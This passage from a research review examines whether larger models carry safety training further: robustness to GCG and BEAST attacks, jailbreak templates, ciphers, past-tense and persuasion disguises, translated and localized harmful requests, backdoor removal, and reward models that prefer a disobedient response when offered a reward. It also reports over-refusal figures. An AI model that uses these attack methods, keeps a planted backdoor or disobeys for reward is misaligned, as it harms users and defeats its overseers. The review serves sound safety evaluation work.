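These results give the ASR on the kind of attack used in training. To see how well the robustness carried over, Howe and colleagues also attacked the trained classifiers in ways the training had not covered.

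Models of every size trained against GCG became robust to BEAST, a weaker attack. Each model's gain was proportional to its robustness to GCG, so size gave no extra benefit. Training on a weak attack and testing on a stronger one favoured small models. After training on random tokens, GCG's attack success rate against small Pythia models fell from above 95% to below 75%, while larger models gained less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models were relying on crude rules, so seeing odd text at the end of an input taught them something useful. Training on random tokens still didn't make models of any size very robust. In Canale's reanalysis, GCG's success rate against every model trained this way was at least 10%.

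Size did help when the adversarial text appeared in a new position. Howe and colleagues trained models with the text always at the end of the input, then tested them with it inserted 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small models improved more slowly as training went on, or stopped improving. This is better evidence of transfer than a low attack success rate alone, because a higher starting robustness in large models would not explain why the small models' progress stalled.

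The result varied with the task, however. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, handled the new position on Spam, but not on Harmless, which is much harder. If this pattern is general, harder judgements require larger models before a defence begins to transfer, and models with billions of parameters could still be too small for some judgements.

When the adversarial text moved to the front of the input, robustness did not transfer reliably at any model size. This test took so much compute that Howe and colleagues ran it with only one random seed, so small differences between sizes could be noise. They suggest that transfer improves with scale but needs larger models as inputs differ more from the training data. That would explain the results at both positions, but the front-position results don't show that a model larger than 11.6 billion parameters would succeed.

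### Attackers' compute against defenders' compute

An attacker can respond to better defences by searching for longer. Howe and colleagues therefore asked how much attack compute $A$ would give an ASR of 2% after a developer had spent $D$ on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the results for each model size lay close to a line with slope $s$, which corresponds to

$$A \propto D^{s}.$$

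For all the Pythia models on the Spam task, $s$ was less than 1. If it were 0.5, for example, a developer who doubled the compute used for defence would force the attacker to use only 41% more. When both sides double their compute, the attacker gains. The slopes were even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

But the lines for larger models lay higher and further to the left, so the same amount of defence compute gave more protection. If the lines kept shifting this way as models grew, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending. This condition concerns the lines' positions, not their slopes, and applying it to future models is extrapolation. Also, $A$ is the compute used to attack a single input, while a developer spends $D$ once for the whole model. Howe and colleagues add that more efficient ways of finding adversarial examples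 could improve the slopes for defenders.

### Extreme shifts and misleading ones

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, an older experiment without an attacker, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) made larger changes to the inputs. They trained reward models to pick which of two responses better followed an instruction, then tested them on other kinds of instructions. They used LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter model from the related OpenLLaMA project. The tests covered 69 shifts from one kind of instruction to another, in two broad classes.

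Extreme shifts used test inputs that were very different from the training inputs. A model might be trained on Python problems and tested on questions about American history, or the shift might be from easy puzzles to hard ones or from English to Spanish. Probing shifts tested whether the model had learned something other than the intended behaviour. In one, the better response was always shorter in training and always longer in the test. In another, the instruction forbade something but mentioned a $100 reward for doing it, to test whether the model would choose the disobedient response.

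Accuracy improved with scale after extreme shifts but not, on average, after probing shifts. The 30-billion-parameter model trained on Python problems judged 84% of history responses correctly, but models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the response that disobeyed in order to get the reward. Good performance on distant subjects was therefore weak evidence that the models had learned to judge whether a response followed instructions.

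To allow for differences in ability, Clymer and colleagues divided a model's accuracy after a shift by the accuracy it could reach when trained on examples of the new kind:

$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training on the original inputs}}{\text{accuracy after training on the new inputs}}.$$

The figure was 87% for the step from Python to history. The denominator also rose with scale on the extreme shifts, so some of the improvement there came from greater ability. Scale still seems to have helped generalization, because accuracy after training rose faster with scale than that of an untrained baseline, which chose the response the language model assigned a higher probability.

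The baseline may also help explain the results on the probing shifts. Trained models tended to make the same mistakes as the baseline, and the overlap grew with size. Clymer and colleagues suggest, on evidence they describe as weak, that models may pick up on features common in pretraining text, such as an agreeable manner, whether or not the training data was meant to teach them. If they are right, a larger model could get better at applying what it has learned to new subjects even though it has learned the wrong thing.

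Distance from the training data does not explain both the GENIES results and Howe's. In GENIES, scale helped even when the subject changed greatly. In Howe's experiment, it helped when the adversarial text moved slightly but did not when the text moved further. The results may instead depend on whether a shortcut learned in training still works. A classifier that had learned to discount text near the end of an input would still work if the adversarial text moved slightly earlier, but not if it moved to the front. Nobody has tested this explanation. The experiments also differ in that GCG searches for each model's weaknesses, while the GENIES tests were the same for every model.

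Small models gave some indication of how larger ones would behave. Across the 69 shifts, the accuracies of the 3-, 7- and 13-billion-parameter models correlated with those of the 30-billion-parameter model at 0.74, 0.90 and 0.95. The largest model was only about ten times the size of the smallest.

### More safety data or a larger model

GENIES and most of Howe's tests concern classification. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B to refuse harmful requests. Their small training set had 800 harmful requests and 2,500 harmless ones, and their large set had 5,000 and 30,000. The table gives the ASR after ordinary refusal training, first on plain harmful requests and then on four kinds of disguised ones.

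| Test inputs | 8B, small set | 8B, large set | 70B, small set | 70B, large set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 7.5% | 3.5% | 11.0% | 1.5% |
| Jailbreak templates | 31.5% | 45.5% | 55.0% | 70.0% |
| Pretended cipher | 50.0% | 58.0% | 96.5% | 94.5% |
| Past tense | 66.0% | 50.0% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion | 84.0% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 72.0% |

At 8 billion parameters, more data halved the attack success rate (ASR) on plain requests but raised it on three of the four disguises. At 70 billion, more data lowered the ASR on everything except templates. The larger set added safety data, but it also lowered the share of harmful requests from about 24% to 14% and included far more instruction-following examples, which may have made the models more likely to follow a template.

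The comparison by size is just as mixed. With the large training set, the 70-billion-parameter model did better on plain requests, past-tense requests and persuasion, but much worse on templates and the cipher. This is roughly what the arguments for and against scale would predict, with the larger model recognizing more indirect requests but also following more elaborate instructions. Even where its ASR was lower, its refusals did not always transfer better. From plain to past-tense requests, the log-odds shift was about 3.3 for the smaller model and 3.8 for the larger one. (The comparison is rough, because the past-tense test used different requests and the larger model answered only three of the 200 plain ones harmfully.)

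A difference in training method may account for some of these results. Wang, Qin and colleagues updated all the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model, but trained the 70-billion-parameter model with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. Three models from other families with 7 to 9 billion parameters, also trained with LoRA, had an ASR of 87.5% to 92% on the cipher after training on the large set. The 94.5% for the 70-billion-parameter model may therefore be due more to LoRA than to size. LoRA may also explain that model's worse results with the small set, which seem to conflict with the idea that larger models learn more from each example.

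Changing what the models learned had a much larger effect than changing their size. Wang, Qin and colleagues trained them to reason about a request and check that reasoning before answering. With the large training set, the attack success rate fell to 4% at both sizes for templates and to 0% for the cipher. Past-tense requests succeeded 17% of the time against the smaller model and 19% against the larger, while persuasion succeeded 44% of the time against the smaller and 38% against the larger.

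Wang, Qin and colleagues believe that ordinary refusal training leaves this kind of knowledge unused. As evidence, they sampled many answers to each disguised request and found that the model with ordinary refusal training often gave at least one safe answer. The 70-billion-parameter model's ASR on the cipher fell from 94.5% to 35% when an attack counted as successful only if all 128 sampled answers were unsafe. But a model with only a 2% chance of refusing on each try would refuse at least once in 128 tries 92% of the time. The result therefore shows that the model could refuse, but is weaker evidence that it had recognized the harm.

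### One correction at every size

Canale's second experiment applied the same training recipe to seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to measure how much training each needed to reduce an unwanted behaviour to a fixed rate. The compute required barely changed with model size $N$ for false answers (an exponent of −0.05), but grew as $N^{0.48}$ for risky statements about matters such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. In both cases, larger models needed fewer examples.

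For false answers, much of this advantage came from larger models starting closer to the 10% target. The rate before training fell from 53% in the smallest model to 12% in the largest. When Canale instead asked how much training would halve each model's own starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 (on a matching measure) to 0.57, with an interval too wide to show that larger models needed relatively less training. The exponent for risky statements hardly moved under the same check, since those models had all started at similar rates. However, that exponent increased towards the top of the size range, so the average may understate how much training still larger models would need.

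The new questions used to test these corrections had the same two-choice format, so they were a mild test of transfer. A harder test used a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Canale planted a backdoor in each of five Qwen2.5 Instruct models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and then gave them safety training. When half of the training prompts contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every size. When none did, 4,096 examples removed it only from the 3-billion-parameter model, and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models still showed the behaviour on most triggered prompts, so greater size did not make the correction extend to inputs left out of training. However, Canale had stored the backdoor in a separate set of weights that the safety training could counteract but not change, which may have made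 it unusually persistent.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, took a model's answers to plain prompts and trained it to give the same answers when the prompts contained misleading additions, such as a user's preference for a wrong answer. They tested Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model. The training made every model tested less likely to adopt the user's wrong answer, without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions.

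Preference training on the same kind of data was extremely effective for the smallest Gemma model, which has 2 billion parameters, but was the worst of the methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini differs from Gemma in more than size, so the difference in results can't be attributed to size alone. Still, a developer who chose a method by testing on the small Gemma model could have picked the wrong one for Gemini.

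## Refusal taught in one language and tested in others

None of the training experiments described so far varied the language of the safety data. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) did so at two model sizes in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They found that the larger model was safer than the smaller one after training on some sets of languages and less safe after training on others.

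### The RefusEU experiment

Krasnodębska and colleagues started with two Llama models, of about 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, from which another developer had removed the tendency to refuse. Before retraining, the models gave harmful answers to 59% and 68% of the test requests, so most refusals after retraining must have come from the new data.

That dataset, RefusEU, covers 12 European languages and 14 kinds of harm. Each training example consists of a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. Every language has 2,889 training examples and 1,400 test requests. A language model wrote the requests separately in each language, so the Slovenian requests are not translations of the English ones. Both Llama models, however, received the same Slovenian requests.

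The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. For a request $x$ with refusal $y^+$ and harmful answer $y^-$, it minimizes

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is its starting version, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer.

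Krasnodębska and colleagues trained each model on four mixes: English only (2,889 examples), six high-resource languages including English (17,334), all 12 languages (34,668), and the 11 languages other than English (31,779). They classify Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource, although all six have far more text available than Zulu or Yoruba. The table gives the average ASR in those six languages.

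| Safety training | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal removed, before retraining | 58.99% | 68.69% |
| English only | 3.29% | 9.06% |
| High-resource languages only | 3.85% | 5.18% |
| All 12 languages | 5.98% | 0.77% |
| All but English | 2.89% | 2.86% |
| Meta's own release, for comparison | 18.49% | 4.42% |

With refusals in all 12 languages, the larger model was much safer. With English refusals alone, it was less safe. Moving from the English-only mix to the full one cut the larger model's odds of a harmful answer by a factor of about 13, while the smaller model's odds nearly doubled. Meta's own releases, which had different safety training, also favour the larger model. (A second set of results for the same two releases averages 21.5% and 5.3%, so the exact figures are uncertain but the direction is the same.)

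The English-only models also differed in English, with an ASR of 0.94% for the smaller model and 0.05% for the larger. The gap between English and the low-resource languages was 2.4 points for the smaller model and 9.0 for the larger, or about 1.3 and 5 in log-odds. (The figure of 5 is rough. A rate of 0.05% is less than one answer in 1,400, so some of the published rates must be based on a different number of answers.) We would expect this if the larger model learned the English refusals more thoroughly but applied them more narrowly. In the other five high-resource languages, it still did slightly better than the smaller model, with an average ASR of 1.4% against 1.9%.

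### Slovenian and the averages

The sharpest reversal is in Slovenian, where the smaller model had an ASR of 2.09% after English-only training and the larger one had 19.80%. Random variation in the test requests cannot explain this gap, since it amounts to only about one percentage point with 1,400 requests. The larger model's ASR fell to 11.14% with the high-resource mix, 4.17% with all languages but English, and 1.47% with all 12 languages. The smaller model's ASR stayed between 1% and about 3% throughout.

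Slovenian also strongly affects the averages. After English-only training, the larger model did worse in all six low-resource languages, but Slovenian and Slovak account for 80% of the total difference, and the two models were almost equal in Polish. After training on the high-resource languages, the larger model did worse on average only because of Slovenian, and both models average 4.0% when Slovenian is excluded.

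With the mix without English, the two models nearly tied overall but also differed widely in individual languages. The larger model was safer in four of the six languages and less safe in Slovenian and Polish. Its ASR in Polish was 8.25% after training on this mix, which included Polish refusals, but 2.12% after training on English alone. Polish safety data seems unlikely to make a model less safe in Polish, so the difference may be variation between training runs. Krasnodębska and colleagues give only one result for each model and mix, so the size of that variation is unknown.

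The researchers conclude that English-only training is not enough to make a model safe in other languages. Their results support this conclusion much more strongly for the larger model than for the smaller one. They also describe the full mix as the safest at both sizes, but their per-language figures show that it was the least safe of the four for the smaller model.

### Why the smaller model's low rates may mislead

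Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model on each of the other 11 languages separately, with the same number of examples each time. The training language made a large difference. The model trained in English had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 2.7% in the 11 other languages, and the model trained in French averaged 3.7%. The model trained in Latvian averaged 22.0%, with 35% in English.

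*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry inside models. Refusal directions taken from languages where a model was already fairly safe, such as English and Belarusian, also worked in other languages, while those from Bashkir and Tajik, where it was much less safe, had little or no effect in any language.

However, a low ASR in these runs did not always mean that the smaller model had learned to refuse in the language of the request. After English-only training, it replied in the request's language to only 47% of requests in the low-resource languages, compared with 99.9% for the larger model. The model trained in French had an ASR of 1.38% in Slovenian, but only 3% of its replies were in Slovenian. The model trained in Portuguese replied in Slovenian 66% of the time and had an ASR of 16.18%. The model trained in Lithuanian did not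 fit this pattern, since it also rarely replied in Slovenian but had an ASR of 16.39%. Still, Krasnodębska and colleagues note that making a small model keep to the user's language can reduce its safety.

A model that refuses a Slovenian request in English has still refused it, so the greater worry is how the model treats harmless requests. Krasnodębska and colleagues gave the models 50 ordinary tasks in each language, such as rephrasing a sentence or making a polite request, and had another model rate the replies for correctness from 1 to 5. After English-only training, the smaller model averaged 1.14 in the low-resource languages, while the larger one averaged 3.48. The smaller model's scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test hardly changed, so the training seems to have damaged its replies more than its knowledge.

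Over-refusal could produce this pattern. Every request in RefusEU is harmful and the preferred answer is always a refusal, so nothing in the training rewarded helping with a harmless request. Over-refusal was not tested. DPO could also have contributed. Its loss depends only on the relative likelihood of two answers, so training can make both less likely and shift probability to some other reply, perhaps one in another language. That might be why the smaller model replied in French to only 22% of French requests after training on all 12 languages, including French.

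A separate test gave equally ambiguous results. Neuwinger and colleagues took a public 8-billion-parameter model trained on RefusEU and gave it 315 harmful requests in English and nine other languages. Of those nine, only Italian is in RefusEU. The model's average attack success rate outside English was 0.0%, compared with 3.3% for Meta's release. Refusal may have carried over extremely well, even to languages as distant as Bengali and Swahili, or the model may have refused almost every request, harmful or not.

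### Differences other than size

The two starting models had different histories. Krasnodębska and colleagues describe both as versions of Llama 3.1, but the smaller one they link to, mlabonne's *NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated*, descends from Llama 3. It was made by removing refusal from mlabonne's *Daredevil-8B* (2024), a merge of nine community variants of Llama 3. Its developer says it then had further preference training to recover lost performance. The larger model, mlabonne's *Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-lorablated*, is Meta's Llama 3.1 release with refusal removed by a different method, and its description mentions no later preference training. Even before retraining, the smaller model replied in the user's language to only 84% of requests in low-resource languages, while the larger one almost always did.

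The larger model also began with a higher ASR, but this explains only part of the reversal. In the low-resource languages, English-only training reduced the log-odds of a harmful answer by less in the larger model (3.1) than in the smaller one (3.7).

The amount of data is a separate problem, because the full mix is 12 times the size of the English-only one. The larger model may have needed more examples of any kind rather than more languages. The single-language runs held the number of examples constant, but only for the smaller model.

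The training settings may have differed as well. Krasnodębska and colleagues list one set of settings for both sizes, with three passes through the data and two examples per processor in each update. But they used three machines for the smaller model and six for the larger, apparently with four processors each. If every processor worked on different examples, each update used 24 examples for the smaller model and 48 for the larger. English-only training would then have taken

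$$\frac{3 \times 2889}{24} \approx 361 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{3 \times 2889}{48} \approx 181$$

updates, at the same learning rate. The larger model had enough training to refuse almost everything harmful in English, but refusal might take longer to spread to other languages.

The training data also differed in a way that would have favoured the larger model. Its starting version wrote the harmful answers in the data, so it learned to avoid its own answers, while the smaller model learned to avoid another model's. This may have contributed to the larger model's good results after training in all 12 languages, but it does not explain its poor results after training in English alone.

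A clean replication would use at least four sizes from one model family and either start from the pretrained versions or remove refusal from every model in the same way. Each training mix would have the same number of examples, for instance 2,889 in English or about 240 in each of the 12 languages. Each model would be trained several times, with the same batch size for all models and a learning rate suited to its size. It would also help to compare the models once they reach the same ASR in English, so that a difference in how well they learned the English refusals isn't mistaken for a difference in transfer.

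Training and testing would both need harmless requests in every language. To limit replies in the wrong language, researchers could follow *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024), which trained only models that could already write reasonably reliably in the languages tested.

### Evidence from toxicity and other safety training

Most studies of how safety training carries over between languages use models of about one size. *MPO* (2025), for example, tests its training method for multilingual safety on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The closest parallel to RefusEU is *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024), which studies toxic text such as insults and threats. Li, Yong and Bach used DPO to train six models on 24,576 English pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, then had the models continue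 toxic prompts in 17 languages. A model failed on a prompt if at least one of its 25 continuations was toxic.

Training helped at every size, but the larger models improved less. In the BLOOM family, training cut the failure rate from 45.6% to 6.3% in the model with 1.7 billion parameters (a drop of 2.5 in log-odds) and from 49.2% to 14.5% in the model with 7.1 billion (a drop of 1.7). The smallest model, mGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, ended at 3.9%, while three models from other families with 7 or 8 billion ended between 20% and 23%.

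The direction agrees with the English-only results from RefusEU, but Li and colleagues suspect a different cause. They updated all the weights of the two smallest models but trained less than 2% of the parameters in the larger ones, using QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA. They think this very likely explains why the larger models improved less. The same difference in method complicated Wang, Qin and colleagues' comparison of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The published averages also combine all the languages, so they do not show whether the larger models improved less in English too, which would suggest weaker training rather than weaker transfer.

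Studies agree more on which languages benefit. In mGPT, toxicity fell most in languages whose sentences the model could match accurately to their English translations (a correlation of 0.73), and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which have the least pretraining text of the 17. *Breaking mBad!* (2025) used supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO and likewise found that reductions in toxicity carried over better between languages with similar scripts and a larger share of the pretraining text. If larger models match sentences across languages more accurately, these findings suggest that safety training should carry over better in them. But after English-only training on RefusEU, refusal carried over less well in the larger model, so either the confounds are responsible or well-matched representations are not enough for refusal to carry over.

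*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a more extreme outlier than Slovenian. After DPO, attacks in one low-resource language succeeded 95% of the time on one model and 53% on another, while attacks in the other languages succeeded less than 24% of the time on the first model and less than 10% on the second. Transfer may also be weaker in languages with less text than those in RefusEU. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that for most combinations of model and language (Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili), harmful requests produced less than 10% of the refusal signal that they produced in English.

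## Released models tested in many languages

In 2023, studies by Yong and colleagues and by Deng and colleagues made translation a well-known weakness of safety training. Both suggested that models refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages with less training text.

That rule often doesn't hold for newer models. When Neuwinger and colleagues tested eight open models in Zulu, the attack success rate ranged from 1.2% to 15.2%, although the requests and the judge differed from those used in 2023. Some commercial models now fail more often in English than in any other language tested.

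### Models that are less safe in English

Zhang and colleagues reused Deng and colleagues' 315 requests, which exist in English and nine other languages, including Chinese, Swahili and Javanese. They sent every version ten times to each of 61 configurations of commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, and collected 1.9 million responses. The configurations come from only 16 models, each run at up to four randomness settings.

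The statistical model comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Three of its terms matter here: $\gamma$, the difficulty of a language for all models; $\tau$, the extra difficulty of a particular request in that language; and $\delta$, a particular model's advantage or deficit in that language.

The data alone cannot determine these terms. If every model did worse in Swahili, Swahili might be difficult, or all the models might be weak in it. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that most requests carry over normally between languages, and they anchor the scale on 40 requests that behaved much the same in every language. Differences in $\delta$ between models are probably more trustworthy than the absolute level of $\delta$.

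Those differences vary by developer. Outside English, $\delta$ was mostly negative for the GPT and Claude models and mostly positive for Grok and DeepSeek. The 22 configurations that did worst in English were all 16 of Grok's, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. They come from six of the 16 models. Grok failed more often in English than in Bengali, both without reasoning (35.4% against 18.8%) and with it (10.0% against 6.8%). The GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with the 2023 studies. But on a second set of requests, eight GPT configurations also did worst in English, so the direction of the gap depends partly on what the researchers ask.

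Grok rarely misunderstood requests overall, and misunderstanding does not seem to explain its lower ASR outside English. Another model found signs of misunderstanding in about 4% of its responses in Javanese and under 2% in Swahili and Bengali. Leaving those responses out raised the Javanese ASR from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below the 22.3% in English. This check would miss a model that understood the topic of a request but not what made it harmful. However, the researchers also read 300 pairs of responses from the models that did worst in English, and typically found that the model complied in detail in English but gave a short refusal in the other language.

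Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, though mistranslations produced some of the largest values. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translated requests and found noticeable problems in 11% of them. One translation turned a request about stealing a car into a question about warming one up.

Zhang and colleagues give no model sizes, so their results cannot show an effect of scale, but they do show that a newer generation can have a higher failure rate. Averaged over all ten languages, the rates for Google's models ranged from 3.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 11.8% for a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, and those for Anthropic's from 2.3% for Claude 3 Haiku to 4.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The newer models may not be more dangerous. A GPT model rated 45 of the 315 requests as mostly or entirely harmless on their face, and the study had no matched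 harmless requests to show whether the older models simply refused more.

### Apertus at two sizes

Neuwinger and colleagues included harmless requests and tested two sizes of Apertus from the same generation. Their dataset, MSafeTemp, expands 200 English requests into 216,486 prompts in 60 languages. Because language models often refuse to translate harmful requests, they first replaced the harmful words with blanks, then had a model translate the harmless sentence that was left and fill the blanks in the target language. One version of the dataset uses generic harmful terms, a second uses local ones, such as the name of an extremist group in the country, and a third uses harmless terms to measure over-refusal.

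| | Apertus 8B | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, original English requests | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| ASR, English requests rebuilt from templates | 6.8% | 5.3% |
| ASR, translated | 10.1% | 13.0% |
| ASR, localized | 12.2% | 6.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 10.2% | 5.3% |

Translation raised the ASR more for the larger model. Compared with the original requests, the ASR rose by 4.5 points at 70 billion parameters and 1.6 points at 8 billion. The rebuilt English requests are a fairer baseline because they went through the same process as the translations. Against that baseline, the difference between the models is larger, with increases of 7.7 points at 70 billion and 3.3 points at 8 billion (0.98 and 0.43 in log-odds).

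The larger model was less safe in 44 of the 59 languages. The biggest differences were in languages such as Hungarian (an ASR of 24.0%, against 10.4% for the smaller model) and Croatian (21.5% against 11.2%). The larger model was slightly safer in Hausa, Swahili and Zulu. But figures for single languages can be unreliable. The smaller model's ASR in Yoruba was 9.6% in this run and 26.7% in a later one.

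Localization reversed the order of the two models, but this may reflect the mix of topics more than local knowledge. After translation, the smaller model was weakest on misinformation, with an ASR of 25.1% against 11.6% for the larger one. The larger model was weakest on cybercrime (24.9% against 8.8%) and on chemical and biological harm (18.2% against 7.3%). A local party or event fits more naturally into a request for misinformation than into one about malicious code. If the localized set contains more misinformation requests, that alone could produce the reversal.

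In a closer comparison on the smaller model, with the requests and wording held fixed, local terms raised the attack success rate only modestly, from 11.2% to 13.1%. On a second set of requests, the larger model had no advantage after localization (9.3% against 8.7%).

The larger Apertus also refused about half as many harmless requests, so its higher ASR after translation may be partly because it refuses less in general. Both models also seem to refuse less outside English, whether or not a request is harmful. In English, the smaller model refused 20.9% of harmless requests and the larger one 15.2%, roughly two to three times their averages across languages. Neither refused any harmless requests in Yoruba.

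### Languages left out of training

Neuwinger and colleagues also used their method to make training data in 44 languages from a separate set of requests. They fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on this data and then applied DPO. They compared the models' results in the training languages with their results in 16 languages left out of the data.

| Model | Trained languages, before → after | Unseen languages, before → after |
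|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |

In these averages, refusal carried over almost completely to the unseen languages. There were a few exceptions, such as Zulu in Apertus, where the ASR fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%. Olmo's improvement came with a large rise in refusals of harmless requests outside English, from 2.7% to 19.8%. Over-refusal rose only slightly in Llama and fell in Apertus. All three models also got worse at arithmetic word problems, with Llama's score dropping from 84.0% to 68.5%.

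These results suggest that a model does not need to be very large to refuse in languages missing from its safety data, if that data covers many other languages. They do not show whether a larger model would need fewer languages. The RefusEU experiment tested that more directly, but it had the confounds already described.

### Understanding more and refusing nothing

When small models barely understand a language, their poor comprehension can hide a failure to refuse harmful requests. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 400 openly harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole with many English words. More than half of the requests were new and concerned Nigerian politics, ethnic groups or everyday life. Native speakers scored about 120 responses per model in each language,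 rating harm and comprehension separately.

In Yoruba, the ASR rose from 11% for Llama 3.1 8B to 31% for Llama 3.3 70B, while the share of requests understood rose from 8% to 31%. Neither model refused any Yoruba request in the sample. In the terms used earlier, $u$ rose and $r$ stayed at zero. Greater scale could make a model less safe in this way in a language it is only beginning to learn.

In Pidgin, which both models understood better, the larger model was safer, with an ASR of 31% against 46%. But it was also safer in English (16% against 34%), so its gap between the two languages was no smaller, at 15 points against 12, or about 0.9 against 0.5 in log-odds. With so few responses, the difference between the gaps could be chance.

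Other models' gaps between languages do not correspond to model size either. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% of the Yoruba requests and refused 55%, and its attack success rate (ASR) was 6%. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini understood 72% but refused 1%, and its ASR rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. Qwen3 32B understood almost nothing in Yoruba and had an ASR of 1%, but its ASR in Pidgin was 28%, compared with 13% in English.

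The comprehension scores need some caution because they put GPT-4o Mini's comprehension of English requests at only 50%, lower than for Yoruba. Perhaps annotators could not always tell from a refusal whether the model had understood. The Yoruba result for Llama also conflicts with MSafeTemp, where the ASR in Yoruba was 20.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 16.0% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The two studies used different requests, and Anyanwu and colleagues relied on human annotators, while Neuwinger and colleagues used an automatic judge.

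### Recognizing violations in African languages

A model can also fail to refuse because it does not recognize the harm. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to recognition by asking models to judge other models' conversations. It started from questions written by experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers and lawyers. GPT-5 turned each question into a short policy for an AI assistant, and other models wrote one conversation that followed the policy and one that broke it. The tested model had to identify which conversations broke the policy. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which fall when a model misses violations or reports false ones.

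| Smaller → larger model | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2 → 98.5 | 77.3 → 87.6 | 69.7 → 76.5 |
| Qwen 8B → 32B | 98.0 → 98.6 | 68.7 → 80.9 | 71.8 → 73.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B → 120B | 98.5 → 94.2 | 81.4 → 80.3 | 75.4 → 64.6 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B → 120B | 97.3 → 95.1 | 84.9 → 81.5 | 78.3 → 52.0 |

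Abdullahi and colleagues describe scale as a "multilingual safety buffer". The results for the Llama and Qwen models support this, especially when the policy stays in English, but the larger GPT-OSS models did worse than the smaller ones. For GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a version specialized for judging content, the researchers suspect that safety training fitted the larger model too closely to English. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the larger ordinary GPT-OSS model also did worse than the smaller one.

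The two Llama models are the same ones that Anyanwu and colleagues tested. On UbuntuGuard, the larger model was better than the smaller one at judging violations across ten African languages, including Yoruba, yet it refused none of the sampled Yoruba requests. We would expect this if knowledge of harm generalizes further than the tendency to refuse. The evidence is only suggestive, because UbuntuGuard gives the model an explicit policy and a whole conversation to judge, while a user's request includes neither.

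### Separating size from everything else

MSafeTemp offers the widest comparison of sizes within model families. The next table covers the 58 languages that have both translated and localized requests, so some averages differ slightly from those above.

| Smaller → larger model | ASR, translated | ASR, localized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B → Qwen3.5 27B | 3.6% → 0.3% | 1.9% → 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B → Llama 3.3 70B | 15.8% → 5.2% | 13.1% → 2.6% |
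| Olmo 3 7B → Olmo 3.1 32B | 21.9% → 13.7% | 27.3% → 12.1% |
| Apertus 8B → Apertus 70B | 10.1% → 13.1% | 12.4% → 5.9% |

The larger model had the lower ASR in seven of the eight comparisons. This is decent evidence that a user who picks the larger model in a family will usually get fewer harmful answers outside English, but much weaker evidence about the effect of size itself. The larger Llama and Olmo models are also newer releases, and they refuse somewhat more harmless requests outside English (7.7% against 4.5% for Llama, and 4.6% against 2.7% for Olmo). Only the Qwen3.5 and Apertus pairs stay within one generation, and after translation the larger model had the lower ASR in one pair and the higher ASR in the other.

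Differences between developers are at least as large. Among the five models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, the ASR after translation ranged from 0.4% for Qwen3.5 27B to 13.7% for Olmo 3.1 32B, which is nearly the same size. The newer 8-billion-parameter Apertus was far safer on average than either of the older models, but it improved unevenly. Its ASR was still 15.5% in Yoruba and 11.1% in Hausa, where it also refused very few harmless requests.

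Even two models from the same generation may have had different safety training, because developers often adjust their methods for each size. Apertus would be a good candidate for a controlled test like the one outlined for RefusEU, because its developers have published its training data and code as well as its weights.

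## Images, speech and mixed inputs

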